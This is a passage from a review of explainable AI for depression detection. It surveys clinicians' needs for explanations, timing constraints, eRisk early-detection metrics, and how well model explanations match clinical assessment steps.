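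Before people consent to a system monitoring their phones or voices, they need to know what it collects and what will happen if it flags them. An explanation that arrives with the flag comes too late to inform their consent.

### A proposal for psychiatry

In *Explainable artificial intelligence for mental health through transparency and interpretability for understandability*, Joyce, Kormilitzin and colleagues (2023) propose that developers make the models themselves understandable. They argue that psychiatry especially needs this because symptoms, causes and diagnoses are linked only probabilistically.

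A review of 25 papers published between 2018 and April 2022 found no agreed meaning of "explainable". Most of the 15 original studies relied on whatever their chosen method produced. Of the eight that used brain scans or recordings, three partly assessed how people might use the explanations, and none did so fully.

Joyce and colleagues divide a model into two stages. The first, $f$, turns the raw data $x$ into features, and the second, $g$, turns the features into an output, so the whole model is $g(f(x))$. They call a model *transparent* if its inputs and features correspond to how clinicians understand them, or relate to one another in a clinically meaningful way. To be *interpretable*, it must meet at least one of three conditions:

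- A person can describe how the calculation turns inputs into outputs.
- The model's parameters have a clinical meaning.
- A display lets the clinician explore how the output changes with the inputs.

Logistic regression, a standard statistical model, meets all three. Suppose that a simple model estimates the probability of depression from two PHQ-9 items, loss of interest ($a$) and sleep problems ($b$), each scored from 0 to 3:

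$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(-3+0.7a+0.4b)}}$$

For a patient who scores 3 for loss of interest and 2 for sleep, the sum in the inner brackets is −0.1 and the probability is 48%. Each extra point for loss of interest roughly doubles the odds of depression, because $e^{0.7}$ is about 2. A clinician can repeat the calculation, question the weights and see how a different answer would have changed the probability.

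Few of the detectors described earlier would meet this standard. The activity models are not transparent because they use features such as power spectral density, and PsyGAT's final network is unreadable. HiMA-MDD comes closer, because a program adds up the language model's symptom scores. Joyce and colleagues recommend a similar design, in which an opaque model only prepares the features and a readable model handles the final step.

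Joyce and colleagues also recommend that developers who use an opaque model to find out which inputs matter then build a readable model from those inputs alone. They concede that using the same data for both steps can make the second model look better than it is, so it needs testing on new patients.

The proposal has two weaknesses. A clinician could follow HiMA-MDD's addition and not notice that the language model had misread the interview. And because a model has to meet only one condition to count as interpretable, a neural network with a good interactive display might qualify even though nobody can follow its steps. Joyce and colleagues do require a trustworthy model to be valid and reliable as well as understandable.

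### Who the researchers asked

In *What Clinicians Want*, an early study from a children's hospital in Toronto, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten doctors for 45 to 60 minutes each. Six worked in intensive care and four in the emergency department, and most already knew something about machine learning. The researchers asked the doctors to imagine an unexpected alert from a model that predicted cardiac arrest or ranked patients by urgency.

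*Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* (Stroud, Curtis and colleagues, 2025) reports Mayo Clinic interviews with 21 psychiatrists and 21 family doctors from one American health system, all of whom had treated depression. They discussed hypothetical tools for choosing drugs, delivering therapy, suggesting diagnoses and predicting suicide. The interviews took place between February and April 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and covered benefits and risks in general rather than focusing on explanations.

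Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, studied a working model at a Danish online clinic that offers cognitive behavioral therapy. They interviewed five of the nine psychologists who screen applicants, and asked them to think aloud while using the model on four invented patients. The model uses the PHQ-9, other questionnaires and background information to choose among treatments for depression, panic disorder, social phobia and specific phobia. The screen showed the probability of each option and the features for and against it. Of the studies in this section, this one is the closest to depression detection and has the smallest sample.

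The most recent study is set in Australian intensive care. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses in 2024 and showed them alerts that a patient would deteriorate. Each alert came with two explanations from different methods. The alerts were correct, but the explanations gave different factors or ranked them differently.

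### Requests about the patient

Clinicians want to see the evidence behind a particular output, especially when it conflicts with their own view. The Toronto doctors wanted to know which variables had driven the prediction so that they could compare them with their own reasoning. They also expected to use explanations to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues, which is risky if the explanation is unfaithful. *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 study in HIV care, also found that clinicians wanted to know why a tool had flagged a patient before deciding whether to act, although some needed explanations more than others.

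In Denmark, the display helped psychologists notice evidence they had overlooked. One fictional patient feared bridges and heights but scored low on the questionnaires. Several psychologists missed that he had answered yes to a question about having a phobia until they looked at the model's prediction or explanation. They could then confirm his answer in his record.

They were less satisfied with features that made no clinical sense. For one patient, the three features that counted most towards a prediction of depression included not knowing which treatment to apply for. That may be a real pattern in the clinic's data, but it isn't a symptom. One psychologist complained that the display left out "the story why the item is important".

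Clinicians also ask what the model has left out. All five Danish psychologists saw the lack of applicants' own written accounts as a serious limitation. One described cases where the scores pointed clearly to depression but the text showed that the person was applying for the wrong treatment. The psychologists wanted to know how severe the condition was and whether the prediction took suicide risk into account. In Australia, nine of the 14 clinicians asked for information beyond vital signs, such as medical history and other illnesses.

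For depression, the missing information could include a past manic episode, a thyroid disorder or a recent death in the family. SHAP cannot show that this information is missing, because it divides the score only among the inputs the model receives. Developers would have to list what the model doesn't receive, and the software would have to mark anything missing for the individual patient.

### Requests about the model

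The Toronto doctors would accept errors if they understood when and why the model did badly, and they wanted a measure of certainty with each prediction. Six of the Australian clinicians also wanted to know how certain a prediction was and whether it might be biased.

The Danish model shows its uncertainty by running 100 times for each patient, with a random 5% of the network switched off on each run. The screen shows the resulting probabilities as a shape that is wider when the results vary more. The psychologists mixed up the terms "confidence" and "uncertainty" but read the shapes correctly, and one said that a case with heavily overlapping shapes should go to the whole team. But the spread measures only how stable this model's answer is, and a stable answer can still be wrong.

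Clinicians also asked for evidence that the tool works on patients like theirs. Nine of the Australians said their trust would depend on evidence and clinical usefulness, and the Danish psychologists wanted data on validity before using the model in practice. A psychiatrist in the Mayo interviews wondered whether an algorithm might be racist or disadvantage certain groups. Answering that question requires error rates for each group, measured in a setting similar to the clinic, which an explanation of one patient's score can't provide.

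Six of the Australians said they would trust an accurate prediction more than an accurate explanation. The group mostly didn't mind when two methods explained the same alert differently, since they would examine the patient anyway. But Rahman and colleagues had shown them only correct alerts, so the study doesn't show how they would react to conflicting explanations of a wrong alert.

This attitude also may not carry over to depression. The Australian tool predicts deterioration up to eight hours ahead, so staff soon find out whether an alert was right. A family doctor who dismisses a depression flag may never find out whether the patient was depressed, and so has fewer chances to learn from experience how far to trust the detector.

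### Requests about the next step

When a tool flags a patient, it creates work for clinicians, and they want to know what to do next. In the Mayo interviews, a family doctor wanted the suicide-risk tool to include a recommended intervention and the resources available. Advice to see a counselor would be no use to a doctor who had no counselor to refer patients to. Another doctor objected to ticking 60 boxes about symptoms to get an answer, and there were many other requests in these studies for tools that take little time.

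Twelve of the 14 Australians said an explanation should prompt them to review the patient in a wider context. Ten wanted information they could act on, such as a trend in breathing rate instead of the length of the hospital stay. Tonekaboni and colleagues give the similar example of age, which may be an important feature but is pointless to show if the next step is the same at every age.

The Danish psychologists were willing to let the model send clear cases straight to an interview, but not to let it reject applicants or make diagnoses. The model's design supports their caution. Its four probabilities are all for treatments and always add up to 100%, so it cannot indicate that an applicant needs none of them.

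Much of what clinicians ask for lies outside the explanation methods described so far:

| What clinicians want to know | A useful answer for a depression flag | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| What evidence led to the flag? | Two passages about loss of interest, with dates | A faithful explanation |
| What is missing? | No information about past mania or thyroid disease | A check of the patient's record against a list |
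| How often is the model wrong? | In clinics like this one, two in three flags are false | A validation study |
| Who was it tested on? | Few patients over 75 | A description of the study's participants |
| What should I do now? | Ask about past mania, and assess suicide risk today | A clinical protocol |

### Why more trust is not the goal

Researchers often judge explanations by whether clinicians trust the model more after seeing them. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the literature up to March 2023 and found only ten studies that had measured this with practicing clinicians, none of them about mental health. Explanations raised trust in five studies and could either raise or lower it in two, depending on factors such as their form. The other three found no effect or reached no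 clear conclusion. Every study had at least a moderate risk of bias. The largest surveyed 295 physicians in Taiwan about their intention to use explainable AI.

Later results in medical imaging are more positive but still mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) counted 33 assessments of trust or confidence. Of these, 24 found an increase, seven found mixed effects, one found no significant effect and one found a decrease.

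An increase in trust is good only if the model is reliable enough to justify it. Suppose that clinicians in the example of 1,000 patients treat half of all flags as diagnoses, without further assessment. They accept 34 of the 68 correct flags and 69 of the 138 false ones. If persuasive explanations lead them to accept 70% of both correct and false flags, they accept about 48 correct flags and 97 false ones. As a result, 14 more depressed patients get a diagnosis, but so do 28 more people who don't have major depression. *Appropriate reliance* would mean accepting the 68 correct flags and rejecting the 138 false ones.

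*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) found signs of such indiscriminate trust. Explanations raised clinicians' trust in the system's decisions by about 17.5%, but their trust was nearly the same whether the system displayed high confidence (6.95 on average) or low confidence (6.96). Trust varied much more with whether they agreed with the diagnosis, averaging 7.55 when they did and 4.8 when they didn't.

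Trust based on agreement is a particular problem for the Danish model because it learned from the treatment choices of the clinic's own psychologists. It was therefore likely to agree with them and repeat any mistakes they shared. One of the five said that the model had gained trust by agreeing, but that both the clinician and the model might be wrong.

None of the ten studies in Rosenbacke and colleagues' review assessed how much clinicians should trust the AI. One, of 41 doctors and pharmacists, found that explanations made them more inclined to accept the AI's recommendations but no better at recognizing the wrong ones. With a depression detector, that combination would produce the 28 extra false diagnoses.

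## When must an explanation arrive, and how quickly must it be readable?

The clinicians in these interview studies wanted tools that take little of their time. An explanation must also reach the clinician while the patient is still there, and its evidence must come from the particular two-week period that a diagnosis of depression concerns. Developers try to flag people as early as possible, which leaves less evidence to explain the flag. When a patient may be at risk of suicide, the clinician has to act before reading a long explanation.

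Most of the evidence on timing comes from outside depression care. One small study timed real depression appointments in which doctors used an AI tool. The figures on reading time and alerts come from other branches of medicine, and studies of early detection use Reddit posts. The need for recent evidence comes from the diagnostic criteria, not a trial.

### Reading time in an appointment

Neprash, Mulcahy and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Primary Care Visit Length With Potentially Inappropriate Prescribing*, timed 8.1 million American primary care visits from 2017. The median physician averaged 18.9 minutes with each patient, and a quarter of physicians averaged 14.1 minutes or less. That time has to cover the patient's history, the examination and any orders. Visits scheduled for 30 minutes lasted only four minutes longer than those scheduled for 10. *Investigating the relationship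 between consultation length and quality of tele-dermatology E-consults* cites a review of 67 countries in which average consultations ranged from 48 seconds in Bangladesh to 22.5 minutes in Sweden.

In *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries*, 17 clinicians in various specialties spent an average of 3 minutes 22 seconds per visit reviewing the patient's record. After they received AI summaries, the average was 3 minutes 4 seconds, which was not a statistically significant change. Clinicians would have to read a depression detector's explanation in the same three minutes or so, along with test results, medications and letters.

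A chart can take up a noticeable part of that time. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* asked two clinicians to think aloud about predictions of whether patients needed hospital care. Both averaged 17 seconds on each SHAP explanation and more than 30 seconds on the slowest of the three kinds they saw. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* found that explanations did not significantly slow clinicians who were estimating the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images, who took 17.2 seconds per image without explanations and 19.6 seconds with them. However, an ultrasound image is quicker to check than a claim about someone's mood over two weeks.

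Assessing a patient flagged for depression takes far longer than reading the explanation for the flag. In the example of 1,000 patients, the PHQ-9 flags 206. Reading all the explanations, at 17 seconds each, would take a clinic about an hour. Even ten extra minutes of assessment per flag would take 34 hours. A longer explanation could therefore save time overall if it showed the clinician what to ask, but these studies did not measure whether it would.

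*Evaluating the Clinical Feasibility of an Artificial Intelligence–Powered, Web-Based Clinical Decision Support* (Popescu, Golden and colleagues, 2021) reports a study of real depression appointments. Seven doctors in Quebec used Aifred, a tool that helps choose treatments for people already diagnosed with depression. Appointments did not become significantly longer among the 14 patients who completed the study. But the study's statistics imply that appointment lengths varied by seven or eight minutes for reasons unrelated to the tool, so a study this small could easily have missed an extra five minutes. The doctors were also free to ignore the tool.

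A later trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, compared giving clinicians an AI's opinion before or after they had formed their own. It used general diagnostic cases rather than depression appointments. Clinicians took an average of 631 seconds per case when they saw the AI's opinion first and 688 seconds when they saw it second, but the difference was not significant. When the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed instructions, the gap grew to 92 seconds and became significant. A clinic that wants doctors to reach their own view first may therefore need to allow an extra minute or more per case.

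### A short reason first, with detail on request

Aifred puts the patient's questionnaire scores on the first screen. The doctor can then open graphs of the scores over time or look at individual answers. Five of the seven doctors found the tool easy to use, but Popescu and colleagues did not compare this layout with another.

A depression detector could use the same arrangement. The first line might read, "Possible depression: loss of interest (3 and 9 May), poor sleep (4–10 May). Past mania not checked." The clinician could then open the quoted passages, the remaining symptoms and the tool's error rate. This line would have to name the evidence that decided the result, since a busy clinician may read nothing else and may rely on it too heavily.

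However, clinicians may never open the detail. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of telling staff at neurology clinics that a patient might be at risk of a suicide attempt. In one group, a pop-up appeared. In the other, the patient's summary panel showed "elevated suicide risk score", and the same pop-up appeared only if the clinician hovered over it. Clinicians decided to assess suicide risk in 42% of 289 visits with the automatic pop-up, but in only 4% of 307 visits with the panel notice.

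That result doesn't justify interrupting the doctor for every depression flag. The 71 clinicians in the trial saw an average of about four automatic pop-ups each in six months. If an alert appeared for every positive PHQ-9 in the example, a family doctor with 20 patients a day would get about four a day, and two in three would be false. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* describes what can happen when false alarms are frequent. After an intensive care unit introduced pop-ups about duplicate orders, clinicians often overrode them, sometimes without reading them, which would leave any explanation inside them unread too.

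### Evidence from the right two weeks

The criteria for depression require five symptoms within the same two weeks. Suppose that a detector finds insomnia and fatigue in a person's messages from March, guilt and low mood in May, and poor concentration in July. No two-week period contains more than two of these symptoms, but a list without dates would appear to meet the five-symptom requirement. A clinician can notice the problem only if the explanation dates each piece of evidence. For a patient who may be depressed now, the evidence of current symptoms should come from the past two weeks.

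Some detectors ignore the dates of posts when they combine evidence. *Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2* (Chiu, 2026) describes one that reads a Reddit user's posts in order. After each discussion thread, it averages the numerical summaries of all the posts it has read so far, so a post from two years ago counts as much as one from yesterday.

In a validation sample of 179 people, this detector gave nine users from the non-depressed group a probability of depression above 97%. Chiu found these users were writing sympathetically about other people's depression or about their own past episodes. Highlighting the words that produced such a score could make the mistake more persuasive, because the words are about depression. The explanation would also need to show whose symptoms the user was describing and when they occurred.

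Medical records can also be out of date. A diagnosis code from 2019 may be accurate but doesn't show how the patient has been over the past two weeks, and a PHQ-9 from six weeks ago doesn't cover that period either. In Popescu and colleagues' study, patients were reminded every week to fill in the PHQ-9, so their doctors could see recent scores beside older ones.

Clinicians need to know about past mania and the patient's usual sleep and energy, so the display should keep information older than two weeks. It should show this history separately from recent symptoms, with dates on both.

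### How eRisk measures early detection

Researchers study early detection mainly through eRisk, a yearly competition that began in 2017. *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025* (Parapar, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes its current form. Each team's program reads the Reddit threads a user took part in, one at a time and in order. After each thread, the program either raises an alert, which is final, or waits for the next thread.

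Losada and Crestani, in *A Test Collection for Research on Depression and Language Use*, proposed the scoring method in 2016. The *early risk detection error*, or ERDE, gives every user a cost and averages the costs, so lower is better. Missing a depressed user usually costs 1, and correctly leaving someone alone costs nothing. A false alarm has a small fixed cost, which Chiu's paper gives as about 0.13. A correct alert after $k$ threads costs

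$$lc_o(k)=1-\frac{1}{1+e^{k-o}}$$

where $o$ is the deadline. ERDE50, for example, sets the deadline at 50 threads. A correct alert after 45 threads costs $1-1/(1+e^{-5})$, or about 0.007, so it is almost free. After exactly 50 threads, $e^{0}=1$ and the cost is 0.5. By 55 threads it is 0.993, nearly the same as missing the person altogether.

The table gives these costs alongside those for ERDE5, a stricter version with a deadline of five threads. It also includes an estimate of how much evidence a program would have by then, assuming that a depressed user joins threads at the average pace in the 2025 data (398 threads over 1,695 days) and writes one comment of average length in each.

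| Threads read before a correct alert | Cost under ERDE5 | Cost under ERDE50 | Time covered | Words by the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 3 weeks | 170 |
| 8 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 5 weeks | 270 |
| 45 | 1.00 | 0.007 | 6 months | 1,500 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 7 months | 1,700 |
| 55 | 1.00 | 0.993 | 8 months | 1,900 |

An alert after eight threads therefore incurs no delay penalty under one version and almost the full penalty under the other. Parapar and colleagues criticise ERDE for this sudden rise and for being hard to interpret. In the 2025 competition, a program that flagged nobody would have scored about 0.11 on ERDE50. One team's program flagged essentially everyone after a single thread and scored 0.10, although only 11% of its flags were correct. The best programs scored 0.03.

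The organisers also report a latency-weighted F1 score, which is the ordinary F1 score with a more gradual penalty for late alerts. The penalty is about 3% if the median correct alert comes after eight threads and 19% if it comes after 50.

Both measures count threads, so an "early" alert may not come early in the illness. Losada and Crestani's original collection identified depressed users by posts in which they mentioned a diagnosis. Some had been diagnosed the day before, but others had been diagnosed years earlier, so most of their posts came after the diagnosis. A program that flagged one of these users after five threads could score well for early detection even though a doctor had already diagnosed the depression.

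### Early flags with little to explain them

Chiu's paper includes results from the 2026 competition, which tested programs on 523 users, with up to 500 threads per user. The table shows five of the teams that completed it. The figures for Chiu's program come from its most precise run.

| Team | F1 score | Share of flags that were right | ERDE50 | Median threads before a correct alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
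| HUGETIME | 83% | 80% | 0.05 | 9 |
| UNED-GELP | 82% | 79% | 0.06 | 4 |
| erisk-cedri | 75% | 73% | 0.07 | 2 |
| Snugi-AI-v2 (Chiu) | 72% | 80% | 0.07 | 8 |
| DeepCare | 71% | 95% | 0.09 | 5 |

HUGETIME had the highest F1 score. The best program of 2025 had reached 85% with a median of eight threads, but it was tested on different users, so we can't conclude from the two results that detection got worse.

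These programs flag users very quickly, but a clinician would have little to read when the flag appeared. Two threads might contain only 70 words by the user, and nine would contain about 300. That is enough for a remark about feeling hopeless, but it is very unlikely to show that the person meets the criteria for depression. An honest explanation of an early flag would often be that it rests on one or two remarks.

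Waiting for more text can improve a program's ranking of users by risk. In 2025, the leading team's program ranked users after each thread. On a measure where 1 is a perfect ranking, its top 100 scored 0.58 after one thread, 0.84 after 100 and 0.90 after 1,000. But another team's score fell from 0.43 to 0.12 with more text.

ERDE can penalise a program for waiting even when its decisions improve. Chiu tried two rules for raising alerts with the same underlying classifier. The slower rule raised alerts after a median of 14 threads instead of eight. It found more of the depressed users (69% against 66%), and a larger share of its alerts were correct (77% against 71%). Yet its ERDE50 was worse, at 0.09 against 0.07. The slower rule required less confidence after thread 50, so some of its correct alerts probably came too late to earn any credit.

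Evidence that is easy to explain may be incomplete. Chiu tried keeping only posts that resembled items on the BDI-II, a 21-item depression questionnaire. A clinician would find such posts easy to understand, but the program's validation error doubled, from 0.027 to 0.055. The filter raised the proportion of sympathetic posts from people who weren't depressed and discarded less obvious posts from some who were.

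Programs earn no credit in the early-detection scores for explaining their decisions well. In a 2025 pilot task that came closer to requiring explanations, programs interviewed 12 fictional people played by ChatGPT, estimated how depressed each was, and named up to four symptoms that best explained the score. Teams' interviews averaged from about 7 to 31 messages. Conversational detection became one of the three main tasks in the next edition, according to the organisers' abstract, *eRisk 2026* (2026). This task is closer to a clinical interview than reading old posts is, but tests with fictional patients still can't show whether an early explanation helps a doctor.

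### When action cannot wait

After a routine depression flag, the clinician can read the explanation, ask about each symptom and arrange a second appointment to finish the assessment. Signs of suicide risk change the order, since the American veterans' guideline puts immediate danger ahead of the diagnosis. (The US Food and Drug Administration also treats software for time-critical decisions separately.)

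If a patient wrote yesterday about a plan to end his life, the clinician needs to see what he wrote, when he wrote it, and a prompt to speak to him now. A chart showing how much each of 20 inputs contributed to the risk score can come later. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* proposes that alerts interrupt clinicians more when the danger is greater. By that standard, a pop-up makes sense for possible suicide risk, while a routine depression flag could appear in the notes the clinician reads before the visit.

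A statistical estimate of suicide risk calls for a different response from a direct statement. The model in Walsh and colleagues' trial ran when the patient checked in, so the alert could reach the clinician at the start of the visit, and it prompted the clinician to ask about suicide. No explanation of the score could replace that conversation, because the model used diagnoses, medications, past visits and demographic details, none of which could show what the patient was thinking that day.

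The trial shows that an interruption leads clinicians to act, but not that it prevents suicide attempts. The model predicted an average risk of a little over 3% for the next 30 days, or about 19 attempts among the 561 patients. The researchers found none in the medical records of either group. Some attempts may have gone unrecorded, but the model probably also overestimated the risk in these clinics. An alert that shows a percentage should therefore come with evidence that the percentage is accurate for similar patients.

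Many depression detectors could not raise this kind of alert because they are trained on scores from the PHQ-8, a questionnaire that leaves out suicidal thoughts. A low score from one of these detectors is therefore not direct evidence of low suicide risk. A clinic that uses one needs to ask patients about suicide separately, even when the detector finds no depression.

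## Does the explanation match how clinicians reason about depression?

*Clinical alignment* is how closely an explanation matches the evidence and steps a clinician would use to diagnose depression. An explanation can reach the doctor in time and give the date of every piece of evidence, yet cover only a small part of what a clinician checks. Even an aligned explanation can be unfaithful, meaning that it misrepresents how the model reached its prediction.

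Most studies of alignment look at whether the explanation names the right symptoms, but an assessment involves much more than that.

### The steps of an assessment

The World Health Organization's *mhGAP Intervention Guide for Mental, Neurological and Substance Use Disorders* (2016) is for clinics without mental health specialists. The US National Library of Medicine now offers this edition for historical reference only, but its flowchart, *Depression Assessment*, still gives a clear outline of the questions:

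1. **Symptoms.** Does the person have persistent low mood or much less interest and pleasure, along with several other symptoms?
2. **Duration.** Have the symptoms lasted at least two weeks?
3. **Impairment.** Does the person have considerable difficulty at work, at home or in other parts of daily life?
4. **Medical causes.** Could anemia, malnutrition or an underactive thyroid be responsible?
5. **Substances.** Could alcohol, drugs or a medicine such as a steroid be affecting the person's mood?
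6. **Mania.** Has the person ever had a week or more of elevated or irritable mood, with signs such as little need for sleep and reckless spending?
7. **Bereavement.** Has there been a major loss in the past six months?
8. **Risk.** Is the person in immediate danger of suicide?

Several of these answers change the course of the assessment instead of adding to a score. If there is a physical cause, the clinician treats it first and then checks whether the symptoms remain. A history of mania changes the treatment as well as the diagnosis. After a recent loss, the clinician looks for suicidal thoughts, feelings of worthlessness, psychotic symptoms, slowed speech or movement, and earlier episodes of depression. If the person has none of these, the guide advises against treating them for depression.

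NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, also tells clinicians to consider the severity of the symptoms, past episodes and the course of the illness. For people with a chronic physical illness, NICE's *Assessing depression and its severity* adds family history and social support.

### One patient, three explanations

Suppose Maria, a 48-year-old teacher, tells her doctor that she is exhausted, wakes at four most mornings and can't concentrate on her marking. She has gained six kilos since the spring without eating more. She is always cold, and her mother took thyroid tablets. On the PHQ-9 she scores 3 for fatigue, 3 for sleep, 2 for concentration, 2 for slowing or restlessness, 1 for low mood and 1 for loss of interest, for a total of 12. A depression detector that analyzes the conversation also flags her.

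The doctor might see any of three explanations. A word-importance list highlights "exhausted", "awake" and "can't concentrate". A symptom profile shows the patient's score on each of the nine PHQ-9 items. A written rationale says, "She reports constant fatigue, early waking, weight gain and poor concentration, which suggest a moderate depressive episode."

| Step | Word-importance list | PHQ-9 symptom profile | Rationale |
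|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | Words about three symptoms | A score for each of nine items | Names four symptoms |
| Duration | Missing | Covers the past two weeks only | Missing |
| Impairment | Missing | Not part of the nine scores | Missing |
| Medical causes | "Thyroid" left unshaded | Missing | Missing |
| Substances | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Mania | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Bereavement | Missing | Missing | Missing |
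| Risk | Missing | 0 for suicidal thoughts | Missing |

The symptom profile is the most useful of the three. It shows that Maria had low mood and loss of interest on only several days, so she may not meet even the first requirement for a diagnosis. The total of 12 doesn't show this. But the PHQ-9 covers appetite, not weight, so the profile leaves out her six-kilo weight change, one of the clues to a thyroid problem.

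The rationale is the most likely to mislead, because it reads like a finished assessment but covers only part of the first step. Maria needs a thyroid blood test. If her thyroid is underactive, treating it may clear up all her symptoms or leave a depression that needs its own treatment. Analyzing the conversation can't show which will happen.

A better rationale would add "thyroid function not tested; past mania, alcohol and recent losses not discussed". A language model could write this if its instructions included the eight steps.

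### Scoring explanations against experts' notes

*A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation* (Bolegave and Bhattacharya, 2025) introduces a way to measure how well explanations match clinicians' judgments about symptoms. Clinical psychologists and other licensed mental health professionals annotated 1,017 English social media posts, averaging about 91 words each. They highlighted the passages that expressed depression and chose the symptoms present from a list of 12. Nine correspond to the symptoms in the diagnostic manual, and the other three are social withdrawal, hopelessness and sensitivity to rejection.

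The posts differ a lot from what a family doctor hears. More than half (56.5%) expressed suicidal thoughts or self-harm, while only 3.4% mentioned a change in appetite or weight. A model could do well on these posts despite being trained on few cases like Maria's.

Bolegave and Bhattacharya had three language models explain whether each post showed signs of depression. They scored the explanations on three measures and combined them:

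- *Span recall* (30% of the total) is the share of the experts' highlighted passages that appear in the explanation.
- *Symptom F1* (40%) compares the symptoms in the explanation with those the experts chose.
- *Coherence* (30%) is a rating from 1 to 5 by GPT-4.1 for clarity, logic and accuracy about the post's emotional content.

| Model | Worked examples in the instructions | Span recall | Symptom F1 | Coherence | Combined score |
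|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | 62% | 55% | 4.93 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 58% | 59% | 4.99 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 46% | 59% | 4.94 | 0.67 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 45% | 59% | 4.95 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 57% | 63% | 4.93 | 0.72 |

(Without worked examples, Gemini's answers did not follow the required format.)

The combined scores make the explanations look better than they are. Every model got almost full marks for coherence, which adds about 0.30 to each total. A fluent explanation that matched none of the experts' passages or symptoms would get that 0.30 too. Leaving out coherence and keeping the other two weights in proportion lowers Gemini's score from 0.72 to 0.60. GPT-4.1 also rated the coherence of its own explanations.

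Span recall measures alignment because it compares the explanation with what experts saw in the post, although Bolegave and Bhattacharya call it a measure of "faithfulness".

One of their examples shows that a model can score fairly well on these measures and still miss a question a clinician would ask. The poster could barely function and was going days without eating. The experts chose five symptoms and GPT-4.1 named six, four of which matched, for an F1 score of 73%. It missed poor concentration and added fatigue and loss of interest. The poster also mentioned taking "everything just to keep myself alive". A clinician would want to know what the poster was taking, but GPT-4.1 treated the remark as evidence of fatigue. None of the 12 labels covers drugs or medication, so the scoring could not penalize the model for this omission.

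### What psychiatrists thought of DepressionAgent

In *DepressionAgent*, Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2026) had psychiatrists judge a system's reasoning directly. The system uses one language model in several roles to analyze video diaries. Three "observers" describe the transcript, the voice and the picture without judging whether the speaker is depressed. One agent then makes the case for depression, another looks for counter-evidence and other explanations, and a third decides. The system does this once for the transcript and once for voice and picture together, and reconsiders if the two results conflict. If its first result is low risk, it analyzes the transcript again before giving a final answer.

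Unlike the three explanations of Maria's result, the agent that argues against depression offers other explanations for a speaker's symptoms. In one case, a speaker described low mood and poor sleep around the time of an exam, but was still studying and seeing people and looked engaged on video. The system concluded that the speaker was probably distressed by the situation rather than depressed. A clinician might well reason the same way, though the system can consider only the alternatives that a recording suggests.

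Five psychiatrists, two junior and three senior, reviewed the system's reasoning on 30 videos without seeing the correct labels. On a scale of 1 to 5, their average ratings were 3.65 for the relevance of the evidence, 3.71 for the coherence of the reasoning and 3.21 for clinical utility. They found the reasoning fairly coherent but rated its usefulness for reviewing a case only slightly above neutral.

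Even these averages are unreliable, because the psychiatrists disagreed with one another. The intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when raters give the same cases similar scores and close to 0 when they don't, was 0.067 for relevance and 0.289 for coherence. Five other psychiatrists might therefore have preferred different explanations, so Zhu and colleagues treat the ratings as evidence that the reasoning is plausible, not that it is clinically valid.

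The psychiatrists' written comments are more informative. They identified three recurring kinds of error:

- **Attributing evidence to the wrong person.** The system took a general, educational statement about suicide risk as the speaker's own experience. It also mistook song lyrics in the background for the speaker's words.
- **Misreading the context.** One speaker had slept badly because of uncomfortable bedding, and the system counted this as a lasting sleep problem.
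- **Reading too much into behavior.** The system interpreted watery eyes as emotional distress and a naturally quiet voice as the slowing seen in depression.

The second error is like attributing Maria's fatigue to depression without testing her thyroid. In both cases the symptom is real, but nobody has established its cause.

The rating scales did not separately cover *differential diagnosis*, the process of working out which of several conditions best explains the symptoms. *MentalSeek-Dx* (2026) describes a test in which 12 medical experts rated how adequately a model handled it, separately from logic, strength of evidence and completeness.

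### Making the model follow the steps

Developers can also build the clinical steps into the system. Sarma, Hanss and colleagues did this in *Integrating expert knowledge into large language models improves performance for psychiatric reasoning* (2026), using decision trees from a handbook that accompanies the DSM-5-TR. They refined the instructions on some of 93 case descriptions from a book of teaching cases and tested on the rest, according to Dolan's *AI chatbots tend to overdiagnose mental health conditions* (2026). In one condition, a GPT model read the case and listed diagnoses. In the other, its answers to a series of yes-or-no questions determined the path through the tree to a diagnosis.

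| GPT-4o | Share of correct diagnoses found | Share of its diagnoses that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | 76.7% | 40.4% |
| Using decision trees | 70.9% | 65.3% |

When asked directly, GPT-4o gave about three wrong diagnoses for every two correct ones. With the trees, it gave about one wrong diagnosis for every two correct ones, but it also found slightly fewer of the correct diagnoses. That drop was not statistically significant for GPT-4o, though in four of the study's six comparisons the trees significantly reduced the share of correct diagnoses found.

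A path through a decision tree could also be a good explanation, because a clinician could read each question and answer, disagree with one, and see where a different answer would have led. But the language model still has to answer the questions correctly. Dolan reports that the models at first confused substance use with the side effects of medicines, and the team had to reword its questions. Yes-or-no questions are also a problem when information is missing. If the tree asked whether a medical condition explained Maria's symptoms, neither answer would be justified, because nobody knows yet.

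Sarma told Dolan that he would expect much worse results with real patients, because diagnosing from a written case is far easier. The study measured whether the final diagnoses were right, so it doesn't show whether clinicians would accept the intermediate answers.

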